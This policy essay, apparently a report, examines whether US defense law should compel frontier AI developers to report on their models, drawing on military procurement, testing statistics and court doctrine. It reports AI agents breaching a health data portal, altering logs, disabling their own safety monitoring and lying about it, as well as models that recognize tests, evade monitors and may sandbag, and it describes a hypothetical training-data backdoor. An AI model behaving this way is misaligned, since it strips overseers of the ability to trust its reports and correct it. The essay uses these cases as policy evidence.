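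The evidence from military operations is stronger. Palantir, a data analysis company, makes the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find targets. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Officials credited it with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relayed a Washington Post report. The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licenses on October 1, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

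A foundation model is only one part of Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps other modules work together and makes the system easier to operate. Specialized models detect objects in images, and the parts that combine data and assess damage are older than large language models. According to the article, Claude did not recommend targets directly. Pentagon policy requires people to select them.

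The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, as Olson (2026) notes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* The US government has also said that the military used Grok in strikes on Iran, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). The accounts differ on how much the models influenced the choice of targets, but not on whether the military used them in a war.

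The Pentagon has also shown that it can change suppliers. After a dispute over terms of use, it ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's models. By September 10, about six months later, it had moved roughly 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, Undersecretary Emil Michael told reporters. It had finished replacing Claude in Maven months earlier. Michael admitted that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whoever the supplier was.

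The armed forces now depend on frontier models for some of their work, but much less on any particular developer. Being able to switch developers gives them bargaining power, because one that refuses to answer questions can lose the contract to a rival.

BIS worried in 2024 that defense contractors might be unable to get the models they needed. Officials now complain instead about a shortage of secure computing power. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said the Pentagon can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, and that it wants Congress to fund government-owned ones. Quarterly reports on commercial clusters would not have helped much with this shortage, since the Pentagon already knows how few secure data centers it has.

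### Models inside equipment

Staff can notice a mistake in a model's advice before acting on it, whereas a mistake by a model steering a vehicle can cause an accident within seconds. Replacing that model may also mean testing the whole vehicle again. BIS's points about reliability are therefore much stronger for equipment, but there are fewer examples of foundation models in equipment, and most are trials.

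The clearest example is Fury, a foundation model for military robots from a start-up called Scout AI. In August 2025, the company announced an Army contract to put Fury into infantry vehicles for 16 months of trials, according to ASDNews' *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (2025). The Army may then buy up to $150 million worth, though it has not promised to. Flaherty's *Swarm control* explains that Fury is a vision-language-action model, which turns video of the robot's surroundings and a written instruction directly into commands for the robot. Scout AI has used it to direct a ground vehicle and several drones together. GovConWire reported that the company had also demonstrated an autonomous strike and had Pentagon contracts worth $11 million. Nearly all of this information comes from the company, so it is weak evidence of how well Fury would work in combat.

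Larger developers have moved in the same direction. In January 2026, the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI are working on the whole project, while OpenAI has limited its part to voice control, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). A model limited to voice control is less dangerous, but it could still misunderstand an order.

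BIS's rule probably would not have covered Scout AI. A training run at the rule's threshold cost about $139 million in 2024, more than 12 times the value of the company's reported contracts. The Army would have had to ask Scout AI for information directly, which it can do as a customer. But companies often make vision-language-action models by adapting another developer's larger model. If a contractor does this, a rule like BIS's might cover the original developer, which may have no contract with the Army.

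### What a military buyer can ask for

A buyer that negotiates directly with a developer can ask for almost anything. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In the 2025 agreements, all four developers promised to share information with the Pentagon on topics including how their models perform, what people may soon use them for and how the technology is likely to develop. They also agreed to exercises in which they forecast the risks of their coming models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise." In February 2026, OpenAI also promised to place its engineers with military units.

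These topics largely overlap with the ones BIS wanted to ask about, including future models and dangerous abilities. The Pentagon got the developers to agree to cover them without using the Defense Production Act. But the agreements may be weaker than they sound. A company can give a briefing on performance without handing over its test results, and the Pentagon redacted so much of the agreements that outsiders can't tell whether officials may insist on an answer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products' risks. The same conflict applies to compulsory reports.

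The Pentagon has also tried to bargain over how a model behaves. It asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates," according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected this language in a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

Officials can demand less information in ordinary purchases. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying, has long required agencies to acquire commercial software under the same licenses the public gets, as long as these are lawful and meet the government's needs. Agencies generally can't require a seller to provide technical information that it does not customarily give the public. The Pentagon's own supplement has a similar rule, with an exception for information about changes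 the government paid for. These rules are meant to attract companies that would not sell to the government if it made special demands.

For a foundation model, this affects several things a buyer might want:

- **Documentation:** The buyer gets user guides and whatever description of the model the developer publishes. It has to negotiate for details of the training data or unpublished test results.
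- **Data rights:** These are permissions to use, copy and share technical information. A standard license may let an agency read a document but not pass it to another contractor.
- **Testing:** An agency can test the product before relying on it, but the rules for commercial purchases lean toward accepting the seller's own quality checks. Running the product also tells the agency little about how the developer trained the model.
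- **Audits:** The usual audit clauses are about money, such as whether the contractor billed correctly. They do not entitle an official to inspect a training run.
- **Security incidents:** Contractors that hold sensitive military information generally have 72 hours to report a cyberattack affecting it. A thief who copied a model's weights from the developer's commercial network might not trigger that duty.

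An agency can get around most of these limits by negotiating and, if necessary, paying more. The Pentagon can also use a type of prototype contract called an "other transaction," which is exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. It used one for OpenAI's 2025 award, which helps explain how it obtained promises that an ordinary software buyer would not get.

It is less clear how well the Pentagon uses this power. When DefenseScoop asked how it had vetted the four companies' models before the 2025 awards, the Pentagon did not fully answer. It did spend months on security tests before approving ChatGPT for unclassified work, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). But a secure model can still give wrong answers. In a July letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked what tests the Pentagon runs to compare models' accuracy for a particular use, and complained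 that it had given Congress almost no details of its AI contracts. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over the buying, testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake.

If officials don't know how reliable a model is because they never asked or ran tests, they should ask for more information in their contracts before the government imposes a new reporting requirement on the whole industry.

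### Approving an intelligence tool

The harder cases involve an integrator, a company that builds a system out of other companies' products. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a tool that reads intercepted messages, flags possible threats and drafts summaries for analysts. The integrator builds the tool around a frontier model, and the agency has no contract with the model's developer. Before approving the tool, officials would want to know at least the following:

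| Fact | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model the tool uses, and whether it can change without notice | The integrator, under the contract |
| Where the messages go and who can read them | The integrator, under the contract |
| Whether the integrator can switch to another model, and how quickly | The integrator, under the contract |
| What data the developer trained the model on, and who could have tampered with it | Only the developer |
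| Serious failures in the developer's unpublished tests | Only the developer |
| Whether anyone has stolen or altered the weights | Only the developer, if it has noticed |
| When the developer plans to stop supporting the model | Only the developer |
| How often the tool misses threats in the agency's own messages | Only the government's testing |
| Whether analysts notice when a summary is wrong | Only the government's testing |

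The agency can probably settle the integrator's part with a well-written contract. For example, it can fix the model version and require notice before any change. Otherwise, the integrator could replace the model after approval, and the agency's test results would no longer apply.

The government has to do its own testing because the messages are secret and may look nothing like the developer's test data. Suppose officials want to be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 1% of threats. They collect a random sample of real messages that contain threats and find that the tool catches every one. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this happening with *n* messages would be 0.99^*n*, so they need:

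0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 299

To show that the tool misses fewer than 0.1% of messages, they would need to test it on nearly 3,000 without a miss. No developer could run that test for them without access to the intercepts.

But testing has limits, so facts that only the developer has still matter. Someone could have tampered with the training data so that the model ignores any message containing a certain rare phrase, and the agency could test 3,000 ordinary messages without encountering that phrase. To judge this risk, officials need to know where the training data came from and how well the developer protected it.

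An agency can still try to get these facts by contract. It could require the integrator to obtain them, or it could sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer. A developer that competes with the integrator might prefer the second option. The Pentagon was in a better position with Claude in Maven because it had agreements with both Anthropic, the developer, and Palantir, the integrator.

Small integrators have the least bargaining power. A large developer may not bother to answer a small company's questions about training data, and the purchasing rules require contractors to pass on only a short list of terms to suppliers of commercial products. The agency could then pick another model, though that is hard if only one can do the job. If every suitable developer refused, officials would have good reason to compel them to answer. But BIS could do that by surveying those developers about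 those models, without requiring quarterly reports from the whole industry. There seems to be no public example of a developer refusing to give the military facts that the military needed to approve a tool.

One of the worst known failures of the Iran war also had little to do with developer information. An American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighboring military base. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Defense One concluded that planners were selecting targets faster than they could check them against other government data. Even all of Anthropic's test results would not have corrected the information about the school.

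### Suppliers and other developers

A developer that sells to the military is in much the same position as an engine maker. It has chosen to take the government's money, and the government has good reason to ask how reliable and secure its product is. The same is true of a developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator, as long as the developer knows about the use. But if a developer publishes its weights, a contractor can use the model without telling it. That developer has not really chosen to become a supplier, so it would be unfair to give it a supplier's duties without asking.

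Most leading US developers already supply the military. On May 1, 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that will put their technology on classified networks. They are Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), the cloud providers Oracle and Amazon Web Services, and a start-up called Reflection. The list includes four of the six companies that signed the White House safety accord in September, all except Anthropic and Meta. Contracts could therefore give the Pentagon information about most of the companies that BIS would have questioned. The list also includes at least one company that BIS might have missed, Reflection, which Warren pointed out had not yet publicly released a model.

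Supporters of the 2024 rule could reply that officials need to know about potential suppliers too. Michael said that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week, so the Pentagon has to watch companies it doesn't buy from. This supports asking those companies about their plans and computing power, but not asking for detailed test results. A company that wants a contract will usually provide those results anyway, and if a company doesn't want to sell to the military, officials will not be approving its model for a weapon.

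Standard reports would also be easier to compare. Each contract has its own terms, and what a company tells the Pentagon in confidence may never reach the Commerce Department officials who study the industry. But agencies could solve much of this by asking suppliers the same questions and negotiating permission to share the answers.

Hostile use is the best reason for the government to ask developers that don't supply the military about their models' dangerous abilities. An Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. American forces need protection from models that their enemies use, including Chinese models whose developers BIS could not question. This is a real defense interest, but it does not come from the US military's own use of AI, because the attempt would have been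 just as dangerous if the Pentagon had never bought anything from Anthropic.

Military use therefore gives the government a strong claim to information about the models in its own systems, and a modest claim to know what the rest of the industry is planning. BIS started with the size of the training run, which doesn't indicate whether the military uses a model or whether the developer has refused to answer questions about it. BIS could have started with a list of models in military use, worked back to their developers, and used compulsion only where contracts had failed.

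## Would developers' reports answer the government's questions?

Even when officials can't get information by contract, a report is worth demanding only if it could change one of their decisions and they have no easier way to get the same information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials plan to spend $200 million on a model that can interpret radar returns. There is a 10% chance that developers' reports would reveal that a company is already building a suitable one. On average, the reports would save:

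10% × $200 million = $20 million

BIS estimates that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year, which comes to $2.5 million at $500 an hour. That is much less than they would save if officials had no other way to find the existing model. But officials could also announce the project and ask interested companies to come forward. If that would find the model nine times out of ten, the reports would save only another $2 million, which is less than they cost.

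BIS named four decisions the reports would inform: whether to stimulate development, which models are reliable enough for defense, which are secure enough, and how to prepare for hostile use.

### Whether to stimulate development

The government no longer has much reason to pay companies to build more frontier models. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A government award of $200 million would be about 0.02% of that. Officials would find almost nothing in a quarterly report to persuade them that the industry as a whole needs government money.

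The number of large models has also grown quickly. When BIS proposed its rule, virtually no model in use reached its threshold of 10^26 operations. The first notable model to cross it was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry. The paper projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

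That projection, made in May 2025, is the best available figure for today, but it is not a count. Epoch AI listed individual models up to about the middle of 2025 and estimated that only two were above 10^26. It was fairly confident in its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. It estimated 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. It gave no estimate for several other models, including OpenAI's o3.

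Epoch AI counts models rather than companies, and some of the models are Chinese, so BIS could not have asked about them. Epoch AI listed six American companies with enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Adding Anthropic makes seven, well within the range of zero to 15 that BIS expected. Officials don't need a reporting rule to discover any of these companies, though they might need one to learn of a less well-known developer.

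Outsiders can also estimate who has the hardware. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes regularly updated estimates of how much computing power the main developers rent or use. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had around 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It was less sure about Google and Meta, which together own about a third of the total but use much of that for other things, such as Google's cloud business. As a first guess, it assumed that their AI labs use half of what the companies own.

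Compulsory reports would replace that guess with a real figure. They would also show exactly where the clusters are, which officials would want to know if they ever had to protect the clusters or claim some of their capacity in a war. This is a good reason to ask about clusters, but reporting once or twice a year would be enough, because companies can't build or move a large data center in a few weeks.

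BIS also wanted to know whether to support particular types of model, and information could still change that decision. A company spending billions on models for programming may have no interest in radar. But a model that only interprets radar would probably be too small to reach the threshold and too narrow to count as a foundation model, so its developer would not have to report it. The armed forces would learn more by describing what they need and seeing who offers to build it.

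### Training compute as the trigger

Training compute, BIS's criterion for who had to report, has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

One reason is efficiency. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers and their co-authors estimated that the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, the figure MIRI gave in its comment on the rule. If that trend continued, the 27 months from September 2024 to December 2026 contained about 3.4 halvings:

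10^26 ÷ 2^(27/8) ≈ 10^25

A developer could now match the performance of a 2024 model at BIS's reporting threshold using about a tenth of the operations, and would not have to report the new model.

Reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer a question, further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI can often estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It does not try this with models like o1 and o3, because their good scores may come from the extra computation at the time of use. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable without a training run that exceeds the compute threshold.

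The draft rule was also unclear about models trained in stages. It covered "any AI model training run" above the threshold and counted both initial training and fine-tuning as training, but it did not specify whether to add the stages together. If the two stages took 6 × 10^25 operations each, a company could argue that it had to report neither run, although training the model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total.

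The threshold for computing clusters is also outdated. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped enough of one type of AI chip to match the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A cluster at BIS's threshold has the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, so those chips could supply about 20 such clusters.

BIS planned to update its thresholds, but it would have faced conflicting demands. It would have had to raise the thresholds to keep the number of reports manageable as companies trained more large models, but lower them to keep covering models with the same abilities as training became more efficient. A threshold based on abilities, like the one in Trump's 2026 order, avoids this problem, but officials can't use it to get information about a model that doesn't exist yet.

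Training compute is still a reasonable way to find companies doing something very expensive and new, but it is a poor guide to which models the armed forces should trust or fear.

### Whether a model is reliable enough

Developers test their models mostly on general tasks, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and using a web browser. A model in a military system may have to handle damaged sensor data, unfamiliar abbreviations and an enemy who is trying to fool it. The contractor may also have changed the model's instructions or connected it to other software. Good results on the developer's tests are some evidence that the model will work under these conditions, but probably not enough to approve a weapon.

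Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how it tested that model, OpenAI added a similar caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advised people to consider the results together with evidence that the model could tell when it was being tested.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI found that as training went on, o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen, in tests of both ability and alignment and even in games. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

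A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters to someone reading a developer's report. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious hidden fault, that the developer's test normally catches 90% of those faults, and that sound models always pass. Suppose also that a faulty model always hides its fault when it recognizes the test.

| Chance that the model recognizes the test | Chance that the test catches a fault | Chance that a model that passed is faulty |
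|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 45% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 18.5% |

In the last case, officials would learn hardly anything from reading that a model had passed. Real models are probably not this bad, because a model can reason about a grader without hiding a fault. But officials can't tell from a pass rate how large the effect is. They would have to ask how often the model seemed to recognize the test and whether it behaved differently when it did.

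Government testers have the same problem, but unlike developers, they can run a tool on real messages alongside the analysts who already do the job, without letting anyone act on its answers. Little in the model's input then distinguishes the trial from ordinary use. Officials also get direct evidence, which no developer's report could replace, of how the model performs on the work they care about.

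Reports of failed tests are more informative than reports of passed ones. If a developer finds that its model invents the contents of files it can't open, an intelligence agency should worry about that even if the model passes the agency's own tests. So officials have good reason to ask developers about known serious failures, but mainly in models that the government uses or is about to use. For those models, a contract can usually require the developer to disclose them.

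### Failures after release

Failures outside the laboratory are better evidence than most tests, and the government has been learning about some of them late. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

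This kind of information could easily change a decision. An agency that had given a similar agent access to its own databases might have wanted to restrict that access in June. It would also be hard to get this information elsewhere, since outsiders often can't tell that an AI agent caused a breach, and the company decides when to publish.

BIS's rule would not have helped much. Its quarterly notices covered training runs and clusters, not incidents. If OpenAI had filed a notice on July 15 and BIS had replied ten days later with a question about recent breaches, the answer would have been due on August 24. That is somewhat earlier than September, but BIS would have had to think to ask. The answer would also have gone to BIS, and someone would still have had to tell Australia.

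A duty to report serious incidents promptly, like the one in California's law, would be far more useful. The White House task force may achieve something similar by agreement, but it has published no deadline.

### Whether a model is secure enough

A company's written description of its cybersecurity can show that it has thought about the problem. It can also reveal an obvious gap, such as having nobody responsible for protecting the model's weights. The description may give the government enough information to reject a model, but not enough to approve one.

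Suppose a company reports that only 50 employees can copy its weights. An inspector might check the list of accounts and find 300 with the necessary permissions, including some belonging to people who left a year ago. The person who wrote the company's answer could still have been honest if they were describing the policy and had never checked the accounts.

OpenAI's recent experience shows that a company can be badly wrong about its own security. During the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents altered log files, and the company noticed nothing for a week. A security report written that week would probably have described the safeguards as working. In October, OpenAI disclosed two other cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely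 denied having done so. An official who relies on the company's description also relies on monitoring software that the company's agents may have switched off.

The Defense Production Act mentions inspecting a company's premises and property, and BIS quoted that passage in the Federal Register. But BIS proposed only to send questions. It could have made the answers more useful by asking for evidence, such as the results of the last outside attempt to steal the weights and a list of the problems the company had not yet fixed.

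How much the developer's security matters also depends on how the military uses the model. If a contractor runs a fixed copy on a classified network, a break-in at the developer won't immediately disable it. But an enemy that steals the same weights can take its time looking for inputs that fool the model. A defense customer therefore needs to know about a theft more urgently than it needs a general description of the developer's security measures.

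### Whether there is time to prepare for hostile use

Red-team results relate most clearly to decisions officials must make. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, officials can warn the operators, pay for repairs or ask the developer to delay the release. If the model can help an amateur produce a pathogen, officials may need to start work on vaccines and detection equipment, which take much longer to develop than a software update.

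The timing of reports matters a great deal because developers already publish many of their results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of cyber ability, as 100%, and anyone could read it on the day of release. A quarterly report with the same score would have added nothing and could have arrived weeks later.

The government can still get early warning if the results reach it before the release. Even after a release, defenders often have some time before everyone can get an equivalent model without safeguards. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That model, GLM-5.3, came from the Chinese company Z.ai, which would not have had to report to BIS.

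Suppose a company finishes its red-team tests two months before it releases a closed model and tells the government at once. If open-weight models keep to the same lag, officials have 8 to 9 months to prepare. If the company instead releases the model as soon as training ends and sends the results eight weeks later, as it could have done under BIS's schedule, officials have about 4 to 5 months. Losing about four months is a large difference for anyone who has to repair thousands of systems.

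The results also have to be accurate. A model might "sandbag," or deliberately perform worse than it can, and so appear less dangerous than it is. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." So although a high score is a reliable sign of danger, a low score is only weak evidence of safety. Officials should want to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether they tested a version without safeguards.

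Warning the government does not guarantee that it will prepare. The think tank IFP argues that the government had over a year of warning that models were approaching the ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own, but was still largely unprepared when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Weeks later, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still did not have access to the model. A report to BIS would not have fixed that unless BIS had quickly passed it to people who could use it.

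### Who would read the reports

BIS is good at surveying industries, but its staff do not normally judge the quality of red-team tests. It would probably have needed help from CAISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The center is very small for the job. It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's allocation, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP includes part of a loan and puts the center's funding at about $15 million. It estimates that the center would need $84 million, about the price of one F-35A fighter, to do all the administration has asked of it. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

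In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, including funding for 34 new positions. NIST had 93 positions for all its AI work, including CAISI, in fiscal 2026. Most of the new specialists would earn between about $144,000 and $169,000, which is a good salary in government but not enough to attract many people from frontier developers.

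NIST planned to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. Fifteen companies filing every quarter would produce 60 sets of answers a year. Reading an answer is quicker than testing a model, but someone still has to notice what is missing and decide what to ask next.

CAISI has lacked stable leadership as well as money. A director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move may give them more influence, but it would leave the center with fewer experienced people to do the testing.

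The public can no longer easily judge the quality of the center's work, either. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI had stopped by November, according to ABC News, although NIST's budget request lists the number of evaluations CAISI publishes as a measure of its performance.

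Partners continue to do some useful work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, an AI company, released a test called DualChem in October to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. If every developer used the same test, officials could compare the results without having to interpret each company's own method.

Congress could fix most of the government's weak capacity for less than the cost of one large training run, so this weakness is not a permanent objection to reporting. Until Congress does, the government should ask developers for less information and make sure that someone reads what they submit.

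### Which items are worth demanding

| Information | Could it change a decision? | Is there a cheaper source? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers and their general plans | Rarely | Filings, announcements and independent trackers | Not worth a quarterly report |
| Location and size of large clusters | Yes, especially in a war | Only rough estimates | Worth asking once or twice a year |
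| Plans for specialized military models | Yes | An invitation to companies to offer them | Not worth a general reporting rule |
| Passes on general reliability tests | Rarely | The military's own trials | Not worth demanding |
| Serious failures in a model the military uses | Yes | Usually a contract | Worth demanding if the contract fails |
| General description of security | Only if it reveals an obvious gap | Often a contract | Not worth much without evidence or inspection |
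| Thefts, breaches and other serious incidents | Yes | No | Worth demanding within days |
| Red-team results before release | Yes | Voluntary testing, if the company takes part | Worth demanding from companies that refuse |
| Red-team scores after release | Rarely | Often published | Not worth demanding unless the company withholds them |

Quarterly reporting suits almost none of this information. Computing clusters change too slowly to need it, while an incident or a dangerous test result may be too urgent to wait for the next deadline. The reasons for demanding urgent reports also depend very little on whether the armed forces use the model, so a defense statute is an awkward source of authority to require them.

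## Does the law allow it?

A defense statute may lawfully authorize questions about safety even if it is an awkward fit for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act for both its 2024 survey and its proposed quarterly rule. Because BIS never finalized the rule, no court had to decide whether section 705 allowed it.

### What section 705 allows

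*The Defense Production Act of 1950* authorizes the U.S. president to obtain information, require reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The president can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and can question "any person," which includes companies, associations, and state and local governments.

Elsewhere in the act, Congress defined a "defense contractor" as someone with a government contract to supply goods or services for national defense. It could have limited section 705 to defense contractors, but it wrote "any person" instead. A developer therefore can't refuse to answer just because it has never sold anything to the armed forces.

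Officials face more limits on what they may ask. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the act. "Necessary" alone would be a demanding standard, but "appropriate" is much looser, and "in his discretion" leaves most of the judgment to the president. Still, the information must help officials carry out this act. They mainly use the act to put defense orders ahead of other work and to pay for more production, so they can ask for what they need to do that. They can't use section 705 to collect information that would only help them write a safety regulation.

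Congress specified that the power includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. This wording is the clearest authority for BIS's ordinary surveys. BIS's rules on settling a survey's purpose and checking for existing data also come from section 705, which requires officials to ensure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate information.

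The condition about existing data has become harder to meet since 2024, because CAISI and the National Security Agency now deal with the same models. If CAISI had already tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, BIS would have to explain why it also needed the developer's results. BIS would have a stronger case with a developer that refused testing. Reports to a state body, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, might also count as existing data. Estimates from a private group like Epoch AI probably would not, because the group is not an agency.

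If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court for an order to comply, and disobeying that order is contempt of court. Willful refusal is also a crime.

The $10,000 maximum fine is trivial next to the cost of a large training run. Courts could impose a higher one, because a general federal sentencing law lets them fine individuals up to $100,000 and organizations up to $200,000 for a crime that carries up to a year in prison. That law applies even if the specific statute sets a lower figure, unless Congress exempted the crime, which it did not do here. Even a $200,000 fine would hardly deter a frontier developer, but its executives would presumably care about the prison term.

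The act also protects companies that comply. If a developer broke a confidentiality agreement to obey a BIS rule, its business partner could not win damages for the breach, even if a court later found the rule invalid. This makes it safer for a company to provide the information before challenging the rule in court.

### Is a civilian model part of national defense?

The act defines national defense as programs for the following, with anything directly related to them:

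- military and energy production or construction
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to other countries
- homeland security, which includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States, reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism, limit the damage from an attack and recover from it
- stockpiling
- space

The definition also includes emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster relief law and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

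These are all activities, whereas a model is a product with many uses. A model inside a military radar is part of military production, but the same model has nothing to do with national defense when an office uses it to write advertisements.

This poses little problem for questions about supply. The act's definition of the domestic industrial base includes sources that "would be reasonably expected to provide" materials or services for defense, in peace or war. Most leading US developers already supply the Pentagon, and officials could reasonably expect to need others. Although the act's definition of a "domestic source" refers to work under a government contract, counting only existing contractors would leave the words about expected suppliers with almost no purpose.

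Presidents have interpreted national defense broadly, and Congress has encouraged them. Farber writes that the Defense Production Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government" (*Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, 2026). The act's opening findings even recommend solar, wind and geothermal power. In October 2026, the Trump administration turned to the act to increase gasoline and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026).

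Congress itself made some of the expansions that Grabow criticizes. The Congressional Research Service cites laws that added emergency preparedness to the act's definition of national defense in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. However, Congress has explicitly included energy in the definition but not AI, so the use of the act for diesel is only a limited precedent.

BIS's questions about dangerous abilities are harder to fit in:

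| What BIS wanted to know | Closest part of the definition | Would the answer show what industry can supply? |
|---|---|---|
| What companies plan to train, and on what hardware | Military production | Yes |
| How reliable and secure a model is | Military production | Yes, if defense products might use the model |
| Whether a model can find and exploit software flaws | Critical infrastructure protection | Partly, because defenders can use the same ability |
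| Whether a model helps non-state groups with biological weapons | Homeland security | No |
| Whether a model can copy or spread itself | Perhaps critical infrastructure protection | No |
| Whether a model's outputs are discriminatory | None | No |

A test involving pathogens falls under homeland security, but section 705 also requires a connection to administering the act, such as a study of industry's capabilities. The test measures how much harm a product could do, not what industry could supply.

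### How courts now read broad grants of power

Until 2024, a court that found a statute ambiguous usually had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. BIS would get no special deference on whether quarterly reports count as an industry study. But the Court also recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a choice to an agency, for example by using the word "appropriate". Section 705 contains both that word and "in his discretion", so BIS loses less from *Loper Bright* than many other agencies do.

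Developers could also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use an old statute to shift electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of such economic and political significance.

The law at issue in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) is worded more like section 705. It allowed health officials to make regulations they judged "necessary" to stop disease from spreading, and they used it to ban evictions during the pandemic. The Court pointed out that the next sentence of the law listed measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and concluded that the general power covered measures of roughly that kind. A developer could likewise argue that the sentence on industry studies shows what section 705 is for. BIS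 could reply that Congress wrote that the power "includes" such studies, which implies that it covers other things too.

The justices are also no longer especially deferential when a president invokes an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), they ruled against tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, holding that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs.

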